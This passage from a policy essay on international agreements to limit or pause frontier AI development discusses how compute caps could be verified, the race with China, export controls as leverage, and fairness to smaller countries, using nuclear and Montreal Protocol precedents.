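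The limit would become less effective over time even if nobody cheated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a training run at the limit achieves what once took sixteen times as much computing. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, but it is much harder to tell whether a few people with a whiteboard are breaking that ban. Checking would depend on measures such as interviewing researchers and protecting informants.

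The researchers accept that their treaty would have major drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the treaty could create some openings for authoritarian rule. The researchers think the risk from racing towards superintelligence is worse, but a government that considers that risk small will find the drawbacks far too great.

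Amodei's speed limit would require states to give up less but would be harder to verify, because counting chips would not be enough and someone would have to monitor the labs from inside. The closest precedent is a 1987 treaty on shorter-range nuclear missiles, under which American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. They checked what left the factory but did not read the engineers' notes. An American evaluator inside a Chinese lab would see the lab's most valuable secrets, and China would presumably demand the same access in California.

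### Sceptics and the fear of falling behind

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers arguing that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global way to slow or pause AI, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described the proposal as short on specifics.

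Time is another problem. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* points out that treaties usually take years, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took three years to negotiate. It expects any deal on AI to look more like the one that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis in less than two weeks. That seems likely, but even a hasty deal needs a way to verify compliance. In 1962 American aircraft could photograph the missiles on the decks of the ships that took them home. In an AI crisis, the two countries may have no comparable evidence unless they have worked out beforehand how to verify what is happening in each other's data centres. This is a good argument for the preparations that IFP recommends, even if no treaty is in sight.

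Many Americans who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose slowing down because they fear that China would take the lead. Anthropic has argued that Chinese labs are not far behind, that a shortage of computing power holds them back, and that they have kept close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls on chips. If American labs were six months ahead and slowed to half speed for a year while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the lead would be gone by the end of that year.

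The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because weaker American models would be less useful to Chinese companies. If Chinese labs lost a quarter of their speed, the United States would still be three months ahead after that year. But nobody has measured this effect, and a large one would mean Chinese labs depend heavily on American work.

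Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the American advantage rests largely on computing power, and that the bills under discussion, such as California's SB 53, mostly require the biggest companies to disclose things. This is convincing for disclosure rules, which burden a lab very little, but it does not settle whether a speed limit would make America lose the race.

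Export controls are the obvious penalty for a country that refuses to sign, as the ban on trade in CFCs was. But a penalty gives a country a reason to join only if joining ends it. In November, Amodei still wanted the United States to seek an agreement with China while "holding the line" on the controls. China would then accept limits on its labs and still lack chips. It might sign anyway, if it feared losing control of AI as much as Americans do. The controls can also make an agreement safer for the United States, because a cheat with fewer chips would take longer to catch up. American negotiators would have to choose between using the controls to protect a lead and using them to win an agreement, since it is hard to do both.

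### Whether such a treaty is mutual

A treaty that only the United States and China signed, and that limited only their own labs, would be mutual in Hardin's sense, though they would have to enforce it on each other. It would stop being mutual if they stayed at the level they had already reached and used their control over chips to keep everyone else below it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar flaw. The five countries it allowed to keep nuclear weapons promised to negotiate disarmament but still have them, while the other members gave up the right to have any.

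Small countries are also at fault when states wait for one another to act. In *William Nordhaus's Climate Club Proposal*, Bertram describes how New Zealand, like most countries, could keep waiting to see what others did about the climate while correctly pointing out that it was too small to save the planet. With no legitimate world government to make laws, pressure from a club of countries may be the only way to end the waiting.

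However, trade pressure works just as well on a country that has good reason to refuse. In the example of the ten countries, suppose one gets no benefit from a cleaner sea, perhaps because it has no coast. If the other nine each impose a penalty of 2, it loses 18 by staying out and 10 by joining. It will sign, and it will be 10 worse off than if there had been no treaty. Its signature looks the same as a former free rider's. A poor country that hoped to use AI to make up for a lack of doctors could be in this position if a treaty delayed the software.

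Two features of the Montreal Protocol reduce this unfairness. First, a fund pays poorer countries' compliance costs. An AI treaty could offer them cheap access to tested models as well as money. Second, when members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can impose stricter cuts on everyone, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other countries that vote. So far, members have always agreed without a vote. Under the same rule in an AI treaty, countries without frontier labs could block a change that served only the two leaders, and no single government could hold up a limit as Russia did in Geneva.
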